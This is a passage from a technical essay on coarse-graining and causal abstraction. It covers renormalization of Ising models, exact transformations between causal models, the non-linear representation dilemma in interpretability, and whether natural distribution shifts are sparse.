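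The list of terms also depends on how one records the spins. *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024) repeats the decimation of the chain with spins recorded as 0 and 1. The resulting formula leaves only a zero coupling unchanged, whereas the formula for $\pm1$ also leaves an infinite coupling unchanged. On the square lattice, the same relabelling would turn the four-spin term into a sum that includes three-spin terms. Counting links is safer than counting terms, because relabelling the spins does not change whether two of them are independent given the rest.

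### Why large-scale theories can still be simple

Renormalization consists of repeating a coarse-graining step and following the couplings as they change. On the square lattice, every further step creates more complicated couplings, so no finite list of them is strictly complete. In 1975 the physicist Kenneth Wilson got around this by keeping only $K$ and $L$ and assuming that both were small. The formulas then reduce to

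$$K'=2K^2+L,\qquad L'=K^2$$

The first equation includes $L$ because kept spins that were diagonal neighbours on the old lattice are nearest neighbours on the new one.

These equations have a fixed point, a pair of couplings that the step leaves unchanged, at $K=\tfrac13$ and $L=\tfrac19$. For small departures from this point, one combination of the changes in $K$ and $L$ grows by a factor of 1.72 at every step. Another shrinks to 39% of its size and reverses sign, so less than 1% of it is left after five steps. Two magnets that differ only in the shrinking combination therefore soon become indistinguishable. The growing combination, which one can adjust with the temperature, is what matters on a large scale. The approximation is crude, since it puts the critical coupling of the ordinary lattice at 0.398, about 10% too low.

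The full theory has infinitely many couplings, and physicists expect only a few combinations of them to grow. Very different materials are observed to behave alike near their critical points, which is called universality. Van Enter, Fernández and Sokal (1992) point out in *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* that the usual explanation of universality depends on only a few combinations growing.

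Weinberger and colleagues call such insensitivity to fine detail realization independence, and count it among the features of the world that make causal inference possible. They borrow an example from the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who imagined having to model a bulldozer with the theory of quarks. If a bulldozer's behaviour depended on the exact state of its quarks, nobody could study it.

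This simplicity differs from that of a sparse graph, though. Near the fixed point, few numbers need adjusting, but the diagonal links do not disappear, and $L$ remains a third as large as $K$. The links shrink towards zero only if the coupling starts below its critical value. For example, starting from $K=0.3$ and $L=0$, Wilson's equations bring both couplings below 0.01 in five steps. Above the critical value, according to *Towards quantifying information flows*, the additional couplings tend to grow along with $K$. A realist can therefore cite renormalization as evidence that large-scale behaviour depends on few quantities, but needs another argument to show that each of these quantities depends on few others.

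### Distributions with no local description

The second checkerboard step is harder than the first because the diagonal couplings now link the spins we are about to remove, so we can no longer sum over each of them separately. Together, the two steps keep every second spin in both directions. For this coarse-graining, van Enter and colleagues prove that if the original coupling exceeds 0.764, about 1.73 times the critical value, no reasonable set of interactions among the kept spins produces their distribution. A reasonable set can include interactions of any range among any number of spins, as long as the strengths of all those involving a given spin have a finite sum. A distribution that no such set produces is called non-Gibbsian.

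Suppose the kept spins alternate between $+1$ and $-1$ like the colours of a chessboard. A removed spin directly between two kept ones has a $+1$ on one side and a $-1$ on the other, and their influences cancel. The other removed spins, which we call hidden, have no kept neighbours. Summing out the in-between spins with the formula for the chain leaves a square lattice of hidden spins with coupling $\tfrac12\ln\cosh 2K$. When $K$ exceeds 0.764, this coupling exceeds the critical value of 0.441, and the hidden spins align with one another over any distance. Kept spins far away can then push them all towards $+1$ or all towards $-1$, and they in turn push the kept spin at the centre, even though we hold every kept spin in between at its alternating value. So no ring of neighbours, however wide, makes the centre independent of the spins outside it.

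A perfectly alternating pattern has probability zero on an infinite lattice. The proof needs only patterns that alternate within some large square, which have a tiny but positive probability. Because these patterns are so rare, it is unclear how much the result matters in practice. *Renormalization Group Transformations under strong mixing conditions* notes that highly untypical configurations often cause the failure, and that a badly chosen scale sometimes causes it. According to *Majority Rule at Low Temperatures on the Square and Triangular Lattices*, the coarse spins often do have a description under a weaker definition.

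Summaries other than decimation can fail in the same way. Van Enter and colleagues prove this at low temperatures for the majority value of a 7-by-7 block of spins and for the average of a block with an even side length. At high temperatures, several common summaries are provably well behaved. In 1992 there was no evidence of failures at or above the critical temperature in two or three dimensions. *Pathological Behavior of Renormalization-Group Maps at High Fields* has since found failures above the transition temperature in the Potts model, a relative of the Ising model whose spins can take many values.

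Van Enter and colleagues argue that if we tried to save the coarse description by allowing a wider class of interactions, nearly every distribution would have an interaction that describes it, but that interaction would no longer be unique. We would learn little from such a description, as with the straightened variables of the flow-box theorem.

### Dropped variables as memory

In a system that changes over time, a dropped variable can reappear as a dependence on the past. Take the two latents from the earlier example, where the expected next value of each is 0.5 times its own current value plus 0.2 times the other's. Call them $x$ and $y$, and drop $y$. Each value of $y$ depends on earlier values of $x$, so substituting for $y$ again and again gives

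$$x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t+0.04\,x_{t-1}+0.02\,x_{t-2}+0.01\,x_{t-3}+\cdots+\text{noise}$$

The next value of $x$ now depends on the whole history of $x$ rather than on two numbers. The Mori–Zwanzig formalism extends this to dynamical systems in general. Dropping variables leaves equations with a term for the present state of the remaining variables, a term for their past, and a noise-like term from the unknown starting values of the dropped variables.

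How long the memory lasts depends on the dropped variable. Here the weights halve at every step because $y$ carries over half its value. If it carried over only a twentieth, the weights after 0.5 would be 0.04, 0.002 and 0.0001, and a modeler could ignore all but the first two or three terms. It therefore helps to drop variables that change much faster than those that remain.

### Better and worse summaries

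So far the summaries have mostly been spins we kept. A modeler can also summarize each block of spins with a new variable and choose the rule for computing it. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) studies a rule that maximizes the mutual information between a block's summary and the block's distant surroundings, which is how much, on average, learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. This calculation excludes the block's nearest surroundings so that purely short-range correlations don't affect the choice of rule.

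Lenggenhager and colleagues prove that if the summaries keep all the information that their blocks contain about the distant surroundings, the summaries interact over no longer a range than the blocks do. The proof covers chains and, under mild further assumptions, lattices of any dimension. But such summaries seldom exist. In a chain, for example, the left spin of a two-spin block carries most of the information about what lies to the left, and the right spin carries most of the information about what lies to the right, so a single binary summary cannot keep both.

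The evidence on imperfect summaries comes from examples. Lenggenhager and colleagues compared many rules for replacing two spins with one in a chain with a weak coupling of 0.1. The rules that kept the most information resembled decimation, which keeps one spin and ignores the other. These rules also produced almost no couplings beyond nearest neighbours or among four spins. Majority rule, which breaks ties with a coin toss, kept the least information.

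A rough calculation explains the difference. Keeping the left spin preserves the block's full correlation with everything to its left, while majority rule roughly halves the block's correlation with each side. For weak correlations, information grows as the square of the correlation, so two correlations of half strength carry only about half as much information as one of full strength.

Bertoni and Renes (2021), in *Minimizing couplings in renormalization by preserving short-range mutual information*, argue that someone who wants few new couplings should preserve information about the block's immediate boundary instead. For a chain with a block $A$, its summary $A'$, and a boundary $B$ made up of a left part $B_L$ and a right part $B_R$, they prove that

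$$I(B_L:B_R\mid A')\le I(A:B)-I(A':B)$$

The left side measures how strongly the two parts of the boundary depend on each other once we know the summary. The right side is the information about the boundary that the summary has lost. If the loss is small, any new link across the block must be weak. A summary can never contain more information about the distant surroundings than about the boundary, so the two criteria are related, but they need not select the same rule.

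Bertoni and Renes then tried all 65,536 deterministic rules for replacing a block of 2 by 2 spins on the square lattice by a single spin. The best rule changed with the temperature:

| Coupling relative to its critical value | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | Keep one of the four spins |
| 0.36 to 0.61 | Majority, with one chosen spin deciding ties |
| 0.61 to 1.05 | Majority, with ties always going to the same value |
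| Above 1.05 | The lattice's prevailing value, unless all four spins oppose it |

### The modeler's part and the system's part

These results show that sparsity depends partly on how the modeler chooses to summarize the system. The same lattice can have short-range interactions under one summary and longer ones under another, and a poor choice can complicate a description that a better one would have kept simple. Van Enter and colleagues conclude that physicists have to "custom-make" the summary for each situation. Block averages work well for ordinary magnets but fail for antiferromagnets, whose neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. Such a magnet has two opposite ordered patterns, and the average over a 2 by 2 block is zero in both, so the averages cannot distinguish them.

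But the system limits which summaries the modeler can choose. A summary can't contain more information about the surroundings than the block itself does, and once the modeler fixes the block size and the kind of summary, the distribution of the spins determines the best rule. The best rule changes with the temperature, a physical condition of the lattice, which also counts against the idea that convenience alone determines the choice.

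Lenggenhager and colleagues' criterion is especially useful to a realist because it does not involve sparsity, yet in the examples the rules that satisfy it best also keep the interactions short-ranged. Bertoni and Renes's criterion gives the realist less support because they designed it to limit new couplings.

However, nearly all the examples are Ising lattices, where the arrangement of the sites determines which surroundings are distant. To summarize a thousand prices this way, a modeler would first have to decide which prices are far from each other. Even if a summary keeps the right information about its surroundings, intervening on it can be ambiguous, as it was with total cholesterol.

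## When mechanisms survive causal abstraction

A coarse model can describe a system well but fail when someone intervenes on one of its variables. A causal abstraction maps a detailed causal model to a simpler one while preserving the effects of interventions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) made this idea precise by defining exact transformations.

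Let $\tau$ be the function that computes the coarse variables from the detailed ones. Each model comes with a list of allowed interventions, and a second map $\omega$ assigns a coarse intervention to every detailed one. The coarse model $Y$ is an exact transformation of the detailed model $X$ if, for every allowed intervention $i$,

$$\tau\big(P_X^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big)=P_Y^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}$$

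On the left, one intervenes in the detailed model and then summarizes the result. On the right, one summarizes the intervention and then carries it out in the coarse model. Both must give the same distribution. Every coarse intervention also needs at least one detailed counterpart, since otherwise nobody could carry it out. If one can add a second detailed intervention without undoing an earlier one, the same must hold for their coarse counterparts. When these conditions hold for a gas, an engineer can work out how heating affects the pressure without following the roughly $10^{22}$ molecules in each litre.

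### Cholesterol and averages

Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but raising it increased the disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Rubenstein and colleagues, who take the example from Spirtes and Scheines, attribute the conflicting results to the lack of an exact transformation.

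Suppose a risk score equals LDL minus HDL, plus noise. One diet sets LDL to 130 and HDL to 50, and another sets them to 110 and 70. Both diets set total cholesterol, here LDL plus HDL, to 180, but the average score is 80 under the first and 40 under the second. A coarse model that represents cholesterol only by its total gives one distribution of risk when the total is set to 180, so it cannot match both. If everyone's HDL were 50 and no allowed diet changed it, the total would work as a causal variable. Whether the coarse model is exact therefore depends on which interventions are allowed as well as on how the body works.

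Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that averages can work. Suppose $n$ variables $W_j$ affect $m$ variables $Z_i$ linearly, and each $W_j$ has the same total effect $a$ when we add up its effects on all the $Z_i$. An intervention may set all the $W_j$, all the $Z_i$, or both. Then the averages form an exact transformation with

$$\bar Z=\frac{an}{m}\,\bar W+\text{noise}$$

which is the form in which Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, restate the result. The individual effects can differ as long as the totals agree. LDL and HDL break this condition because their total effects are 1 and $-1$.

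Janzing and Garrido Mejia give an example where even the direction of the arrow between the coarse variables is unclear. $X_1$ causes $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ causes $X_2$, and each effect copies its cause. The coarse variables are the averages $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$.

| Action | Change in $\bar X$ | Change in $\bar Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $X_1$ by 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Raise $X_2$ by 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Raise $Y_1$ by 2 | 0 | 1 |
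| Raise $Y_2$ by 2 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who can act only on $X_1$ and $Y_1$ will conclude that $\bar X$ causes $\bar Y$, while someone who can act only on $X_2$ and $Y_2$ will conclude that $\bar Y$ causes $\bar X$. Raising $X_1$ by $1+c$ and $X_2$ by $1-c$ always raises $\bar X$ by 1, but it raises $\bar Y$ by $(1+c)/2$, which can be any number depending on $c$.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the causal direction depends on both the system and the available actions, as it did for their urn. A realist can correctly answer that the arrows between the four original variables are the same for everyone, but economists often work only with the aggregates, such as an index of consumer confidence that combines many people's beliefs.

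*From Local to Cluster* (2026) removes the ambiguity by defining an intervention on a group as setting every variable in it. But one then has to specify all the detail that the average was meant to hide.

### Stricter definitions

Exact transformations can relate models that have nothing to do with each other. Beckers and Halpern take any two models, allow no intervention except doing nothing, and give the noise a single value with certainty. Each model then has only one possible outcome. A map that sends every state of one model to the outcome of the other satisfies the definition, and it does so in both directions. They therefore propose a series of stricter notions:

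| Notion | Added requirement |
|---|---|
| Uniform transformation | For every noise distribution in the detailed model, some noise distribution makes the coarse model match |
| $\tau$-abstraction | $\tau$ reaches every coarse state and also determines how interventions correspond |
| Strong abstraction | Every intervention on the coarse variables is allowed |
| Constructive abstraction | Each coarse variable summarizes its own group of detailed variables, and the groups do not overlap |

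Uniform transformations are still too permissive, because they can make an arrow disappear. Beckers and Halpern give an example with two models. In the first, $X_2$ copies $X_1$, and the only allowed interventions set $X_1$. In the second, the two variables are unrelated, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. Each model is a uniform transformation of the other, so a graph with an arrow counts as equivalent to one without. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes an exact transformation that loses a causal link in a similar way, and notes that allowing fewer interventions puts a weaker constraint on how the two levels relate. A $\tau$-abstraction rules out Beckers and Halpern's example, because $\tau$ leaves the variables unchanged and so must leave the interventions unchanged too.

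*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) uses a different formalism that requires the levels to agree whatever the probabilities are, so a convenient choice of noise cannot hide a mismatch. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, although Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive under some minor technical conditions.

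### One detailed change, several coarse changes

Even when a detailed model and a coarse model agree about interventions, changing one mechanism in the detailed model can change more than one in the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity $v$, height $h$ and mass $m$, none of which affects the others. The coarse variables are its kinetic energy, $\tfrac12mv^2$, and its potential energy, $9.81\,mh$. Doubling the mass changes one detailed mechanism but doubles both energies. Because neither energy causes the other, both coarse mechanisms have changed.

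Beckers and Halpern show that these energies are not a strong abstraction. The problem is that mass contributes to both coarse variables, which a constructive abstraction does not allow. They recover a $\tau$-abstraction by excluding interventions that change mass alone, but a leak in a water tank can change mass alone.

Separate groups are not enough either. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which two insurance companies sell the same three plans. At either company, a claim is approved with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, and 0.1 under plan 2. Company 1 sells the plans in proportions 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and company 2 in proportions 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. If an analyst merges plans 1 and 2 into a single "cheap" category, a claim on a cheap plan is approved with probability 0.74 at company 1 and 0.26 at company 2, so the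 coarse graph needs an extra arrow from company to claim.

Writing $z$ for the company, $x$ for the plan, $c$ for the merged class and $y$ for the outcome of the claim, the coarse mechanism is

$$P(y\mid c,z)=\sum_{x\in c}P(x\mid c,z)\,P(y\mid x)$$

The factor $P(y\mid x)$ is the detailed mechanism of the claim, but $P(x\mid c,z)$ comes from the detailed mechanism of the plan. A company that changes only what it sells can therefore also alter the coarse mechanism of the claim. In every row after the first, company 1 has changed only its proportions.

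| Company 1's sales of plans 1, 2 and 3 | Share of cheap plans | Approval rate for cheap plans | Share of plans 1 and 3 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.16, 0.04, 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

With sales of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, one detailed change becomes two coarse ones. With 0.16, 0.04 and 0.80, it remains one change, because company 1 still sells four of plan 1 for every one of plan 2. With 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, only the coarse mechanism for the claim changes, so the analyst would wrongly suspect that the company had become stricter about claims. If the type of cheap plan also affected renewals and complaints, their coarse mechanisms could change too.

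The coarse mechanisms can also stop varying independently across environments. Suppose company 1 always sells plan 2 to a tenth of its customers, while its share of plan 1 varies from year to year. The share of cheap plans and their approval rate then rise and fall together, even though every plan's approval rate is fixed.

By the formula, a change in sales leaves the mechanism of the claim unchanged if the merged plans have the same effect on claims, or if their proportions within the merged class stay the same. Xia and Bareinboim call a general version of the first requirement the abstract invariance condition. It says that detailed states with the same summary must have the same coarse consequences, whatever the noise.

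If this condition holds before and after a change, the groups do not overlap or affect one another in a cycle, and their noise terms are independent, then changing one detailed mechanism alters at most the coarse mechanism of its own group. This is because each group responds only to the coarse values of its causes. The condition must still hold after the change because, if insurers began to treat two merged plans differently, the coarse mechanism of the claim would start to depend on the sales mix. The averages $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ violate the requirement about cycles, since each of their groups contains a cause of something in the other.

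One can also choose the map so that the condition holds. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) builds coarse variables by grouping detailed states that have the same effect. In the claims example, this means merging plans 1 and 3. The approval rate is then 0.9 for the merged class and 0.1 for plan 2 whatever the companies sell, and the extra arrow disappears. This helps the realist, because grouping states by their effects produces the sparser graph without using sparsity as a criterion. But the classes depend on which effects the analyst cares about. If she also wants to predict the price, she cannot merge any of the plans, because plans 1 and 3 differ in price.

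### Realization independence

The abstract invariance condition is an exact form of realization independence, Weinberger and colleagues' term for insensitivity to fine detail. Temperature has this property to a very good approximation. If all the molecules in a cylinder flew parallel to the piston's face, the gas would hardly press on it. But no ordinary burner produces such an arrangement, and collisions with one another and with the walls would soon scatter the molecules. Coarse-graining can also turn a dense change into a sparse one. Heating changes the motion of almost every molecule, but for most purposes it can be described as a single change in temperature.

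Total cholesterol lacks realization independence because ordinary diets produce different mixtures of LDL and HDL. Whether a coarse variable has this property depends on both the laws of the system and how its detailed states come about. One can test for it by comparing different realizations. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) draws detailed interventions compatible with a given coarse one and runs them in a simulation. The tester still has to decide how often to draw each realization, and an average over mostly harmless ones could hide a harmful one.

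Xia and Bareinboim give coarse interventions a definite meaning even without realization independence. They interpret "give this customer a cheap plan" as choosing a cheap plan at random, in the proportions the company currently sells them. They prove that a coarse model built this way gives the same answers as the detailed one to every question posed in coarse terms. But those answers depend on the current sales mix. The effect of a cheap plan at company 1 is 0.74 today and would be 0.26 after the last change in the table. For a customer who asks for plan 1 by name, the probability is 0.9 in both cases.

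Using natural proportions also risks mistaking confounding for an effect. In the extreme case described in *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), the "intervention" consists of waiting until the components happen to add up to the desired total. The paper points out that the total can then appear to affect the outcome even if no component does. Suppose that age raised the risk of heart disease and the levels of both kinds of cholesterol, while cholesterol itself did nothing. People with a high total would still have more heart disease, so waiting for high totals would make cholesterol look harmful. Xia and Bareinboim's lottery avoids this problem in the insurance example by leaving each customer's company as it is.

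Biologists face a related difficulty when they measure the total gene activity of many cells at once. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) proves that these totals preserve the conditional independences of the individual cells in linear systems. In nonlinear systems they generally do not, so a method that infers causal arrows from the totals can get them wrong.

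### Maps that can be arbitrarily complex

So far the maps have been simple sums, averages and mergers. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when any map is allowed. They study neural networks, where researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The algorithm is the coarse causal model, and the neurons' activities are the detailed variables.

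In such a test, the researcher uses an invertible function, called an alignment map, to convert a layer's activations into new variables, and assigns some of these to a variable of the algorithm. She then replaces their values with those they would have had for a different input, converts the new variables back into activations, and runs the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the output matches the algorithm's prediction.

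Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted alignment maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, in the sense this test uses. The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
3. Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of steps in the algorithm.
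5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because a layer that keeps all inputs distinct still contains all the information about the input. A sufficiently complex map can therefore treat each case separately and send the altered state to a pattern of activity that produces the required output. The map itself then performs the computation that the algorithm was supposed to explain.

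In experiments, Sutter and colleagues could learn such maps even for networks that did not solve the task. In one task, a language model has to name the recipient in a sentence where one person gives something to another. The algorithm has a single inner variable, which records the order of the names. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy on models of every size before any training, when their parameters were random. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on a fully trained model.

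In a second task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs had the same relation, either both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the intermediate results were easier to find earlier in the network. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was near its maximum in every layer, so this apparent difference between layers disappeared. One algorithm, which only copied the first input, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small to always reach perfect alignment in practice.

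Beckers and Halpern's strictest requirement, that the detailed variables fall into separate groups, does not solve the problem, because the alignment map first mixes the neurons into new variables that form such groups. The requirement constrains the map only if there is a reason to prefer the neurons themselves, just as there had to be a reason to describe the two masses by their positions instead of their modes.

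Researchers have proposed several restrictions on the maps. One is to allow only groups of individual neurons, which assumes that neurons are the natural units of a network. Another is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces, though evidence of exceptions is growing. One could also penalize complex maps or report accuracy together with complexity. Researchers tried both in an earlier debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activity, but did not reach agreement. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to choose among these options.

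It may help to require that a map also work on new kinds of inputs, since the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data. The inputs would have to differ in kind because the accuracies above already come from inputs held back during training. Untrained networks seem a better control, because if we can find the algorithm in random parameters with some class of maps, then finding it in a trained network with the same class does not show that training put it there. Linear maps pass this test in the naming task, which is a reason to use them there, but not to think that all systems encode things linearly.

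For physical systems, the limits on what people can do provide some restriction, since nobody can set an arbitrarily complicated function of the velocities of a gas's molecules. This justification suits the relational position but is of little use for neural networks, where researchers can overwrite any activation they like.

### Causal emergence

A map from a detailed model to a coarse one can also make the coarse model look more causal. In 2013, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi argued that "macro can beat micro" and called this causal emergence. Their measure, effective information, is the mutual information between cause and effect when one sets the cause to each of its states with equal probability.

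Suppose a system has four states. From each of the first three, it moves to one of those three at random, and from the fourth it always returns to the fourth. The effective information is 0.81 bits. Merging the first three states gives a coarse model with two states, each of which always leads to itself, and raises the effective information to 1 bit.

Eberhardt and Lee criticize such gains as effects of the map. In this example, merging the states also changed the interventions. Equal probabilities for the two coarse states mean a probability of 1/2 for the fourth state and 1/6 for each of the others, instead of 1/4 for all four. With these new probabilities, the detailed model also has exactly 1 bit. As with the blocks of spins, summarizing never adds information if both calculations use the same interventions. The system has two parts between which it never moves, in the detailed description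 as well as the coarse one.

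## Whether natural distribution shifts are sparse

The columns of a census table or a hospital record are coarse variables, so a single change at a finer level of detail can alter several of their mechanisms, or none. We can't determine from theorems about abstraction how many mechanisms differ between two states or two decades. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis predicts that usually only a few do.

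To test whether natural shifts are sparse, a researcher needs variables and a causal graph that somebody fixed before looking at the shifts. Choosing the graph that gives the fewest changes, as Perry and colleagues do, would make the test circular. Her method of finding environments must not favour sparse shifts either. Laboratory experiments that alter one thing at a time produce sparse shifts by design. A collection of cases in which a predictive model failed has a different bias, since it will contain too many changes to whatever the model was predicting. She also needs a rule for deciding when a mechanism has changed.

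### When a mechanism counts as changed

Suppose a yes-or-no variable has no causes in the graph and equals 1 with probability 0.50 in one environment and 0.51 in another. With $n$ cases from each environment, the standard error of the difference (its typical sampling error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50\times0.50}{n}+\frac{0.51\times0.49}{n}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

With 20,000 cases per environment, the standard error of the difference is 0.005. The difference of 0.01 is then two standard errors, roughly where researchers start to call a difference statistically significant. Two real populations rarely agree to within one percentage point, so with enough data almost every mechanism will look changed.

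The count of changes therefore depends on the sample size. Take ten such variables with probabilities near one half, which change by 0.30, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.015, 0.012, 0.006, 0.004 and 0.002. If the samples reproduce these differences exactly, the following numbers of them reach two standard errors:

| Cases per environment | Smallest difference that counts | Mechanisms that look changed |
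|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.100 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0.032 | 3 |
| 20,000 | 0.010 | 7 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.001 | 10 |

The same shift looks sparse in a small survey and completely dense in a national register.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, studied eight data sets on subjects such as food stamps, unemployment and hospital readmission. In each, they tested whether four distributions differ between environments: those of the features, of the outcome, of the features given the outcome, and of the outcome given the features. With samples of 40,000, all 32 tests found a significant difference. Several of their estimates are impossibly large for a yes-or-no outcome, so the sizes are unreliable. Even without that problem, significance in samples this large would not show that the differences matter.

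One can avoid a threshold by measuring how the total change divides among the mechanisms. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to data drawn from $P$. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If two environments share a causal graph, the divergence between their joint distributions is a sum with one term per mechanism:

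$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i \mathbb E_{P}\,D\big(P(X_i\mid\mathbf{PA}_i)\,\|\,Q(X_i\mid\mathbf{PA}_i)\big)$$

Between the first two environments of the two-variable example, the total is 0.22 in both factorizations. In the causal factorization, all of it comes from $P(X)$, while in the reverse factorization, 47% comes from $P(Y)$ and 53% from $P(X\mid Y)$. By this measure, a shift is sparse if a few mechanisms account for most of the total, though the researcher has to choose how large a share counts as "most". A larger sample makes the shares more accurate but doesn't systematically make shifts look denser.

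### One change that looks like several

Suppose five yes-or-no variables do not affect one another but share a hidden cause, a local recession. Each variable equals 1 with probability 0.5 in a recession and 0.1 otherwise. If the share of places in recession rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the probability that each variable equals 1 rises from 0.18 to 0.34. Only the mechanism behind the recession has changed, but a researcher who does not observe the recession will count five changes.

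How cases are selected for the data can have a similar effect. Suppose half of a population smokes, and 40% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have a particular disease. One data set covers everyone, and the other comes from a hospital that records everyone with the disease but only a quarter of those without it.

| Quantity | Whole population | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who smoke | 0.50 | 0.58 |
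| Share of smokers who are ill | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Share of non-smokers who are ill | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Both mechanisms in the graph from smoking to illness look changed, although people smoke and fall ill exactly as before.

*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* proves a general version of both examples for systems with a single hidden variable. Except at special parameter values, a change in a hidden common cause makes its direct effects appear to change, and a change in the selection rule makes everything upstream of the selection appear to change. The paper tells the two cases apart by checking whether the group of variables that change together includes all the causes of each member, as it should under selection.

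This method cannot test the sparsity hypothesis, because it assumes sparse changes. A realist could also explain away any dense shift by supposing that one hidden cause changed. Unless we know something else about that cause, it is only a label for the environment. The explanation becomes testable if someone measures the supposed cause and checks whether the other mechanisms are stable once the graph includes it.

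### Simulated shifts and a protein network

Perry and colleagues tested their Mechanism Shift Score mostly on simulated data. In one set of experiments, they generated random graphs with six variables and changed half of the mechanisms in each of five environments. When they gave the method the exact list of conditional distributions that had changed, it recovered more of the graph as they added environments. It recovered the graph more slowly when changes were very rare or very common, as their theory predicts. In another set, they drew 500 cases from each of three environments, changed two mechanisms in each, and used statistical tests to detect the changes. In both sets, they chose how many mechanisms would change, so the results cannot show how many change in nature.

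Perry and colleagues' one real data set contains measurements of 11 proteins in cells under nine experimental conditions. The method started from the accepted network with the directions of only some arrows given. It recovered most of the remaining directions, and they report that the others are unsettled in the literature. This is indirect evidence that some mechanisms stayed the same, because the method cannot determine directions when every mechanism changes in every comparison. But the paper does not report how many changed, and biologists created the conditions deliberately, so these were not natural shifts.

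Perry and colleagues expect shifts to be sparse at an intermediate level of detail, where only a few changes are large enough to detect. At the level of microscopic physical laws, no mechanism ever changes, while in a model with very few variables, every mechanism may change because so many causes are missing. If they are right, natural shifts in the same system can be sparse at one level of detail and not at another. This fits the descriptive position, although a realist can add that the system determines at which levels the shifts are sparse.

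### When the relation between features and outcome changes

Most studies of natural shifts in tabular data divide the variables into an outcome $Y$ and the features $X$ used to predict it, then examine whether $P(X)$ or $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on US census and traffic data from one place or year and tested them on data from another. They divided the lost accuracy between the two kinds of change by comparing models on cases that are common in both the training and test data.

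| Outcome | Trained on, tested on | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to $P(Y\mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

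They examined 169 pairs of environments in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. In 87.2% of these, the change in $P(Y\mid X)$ accounted for more than half of the loss. (The introduction of the paper puts the figure at 80%.)

A changed $P(Y\mid X)$ is compatible with a sparse shift. If the features are exactly the direct causes of the outcome, and nothing hidden affects both, the change means that the outcome's mechanism has changed. The study does not show whether other mechanisms changed as well, because it treats all the features as a single block, and a change in $P(X)$ could come from one mechanism or many.

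$P(Y\mid X)$ can also change when the outcome's mechanism has not, if the features include effects of the outcome. This happens in the two-variable example if we predict the cause from the effect. The first and third environments differ only in the mechanism of the effect, but the probability of the cause given the effect falls from 0.82 to 0.78.

The selection of pairs also matters, because Liu and colleagues kept only those with a large loss of accuracy, which would exclude a change in the features that does little harm to predictions. In five popular benchmarks that compare demographic groups, they found that a model trained on the largest group did almost as well on the smallest group as the best model for that group. The relation between features and outcome seems to have been fairly stable there.

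*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 revision of the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), covers 172 pairs from eight data sets and again finds that changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ are the most common kind. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses 7,650 shifts between places in three data sets. This number equals three times the number of ordered pairs of 51 places, so the researchers probably did not select shifts by size. But they aimed to help models adapt to such shifts and did not count changed mechanisms.

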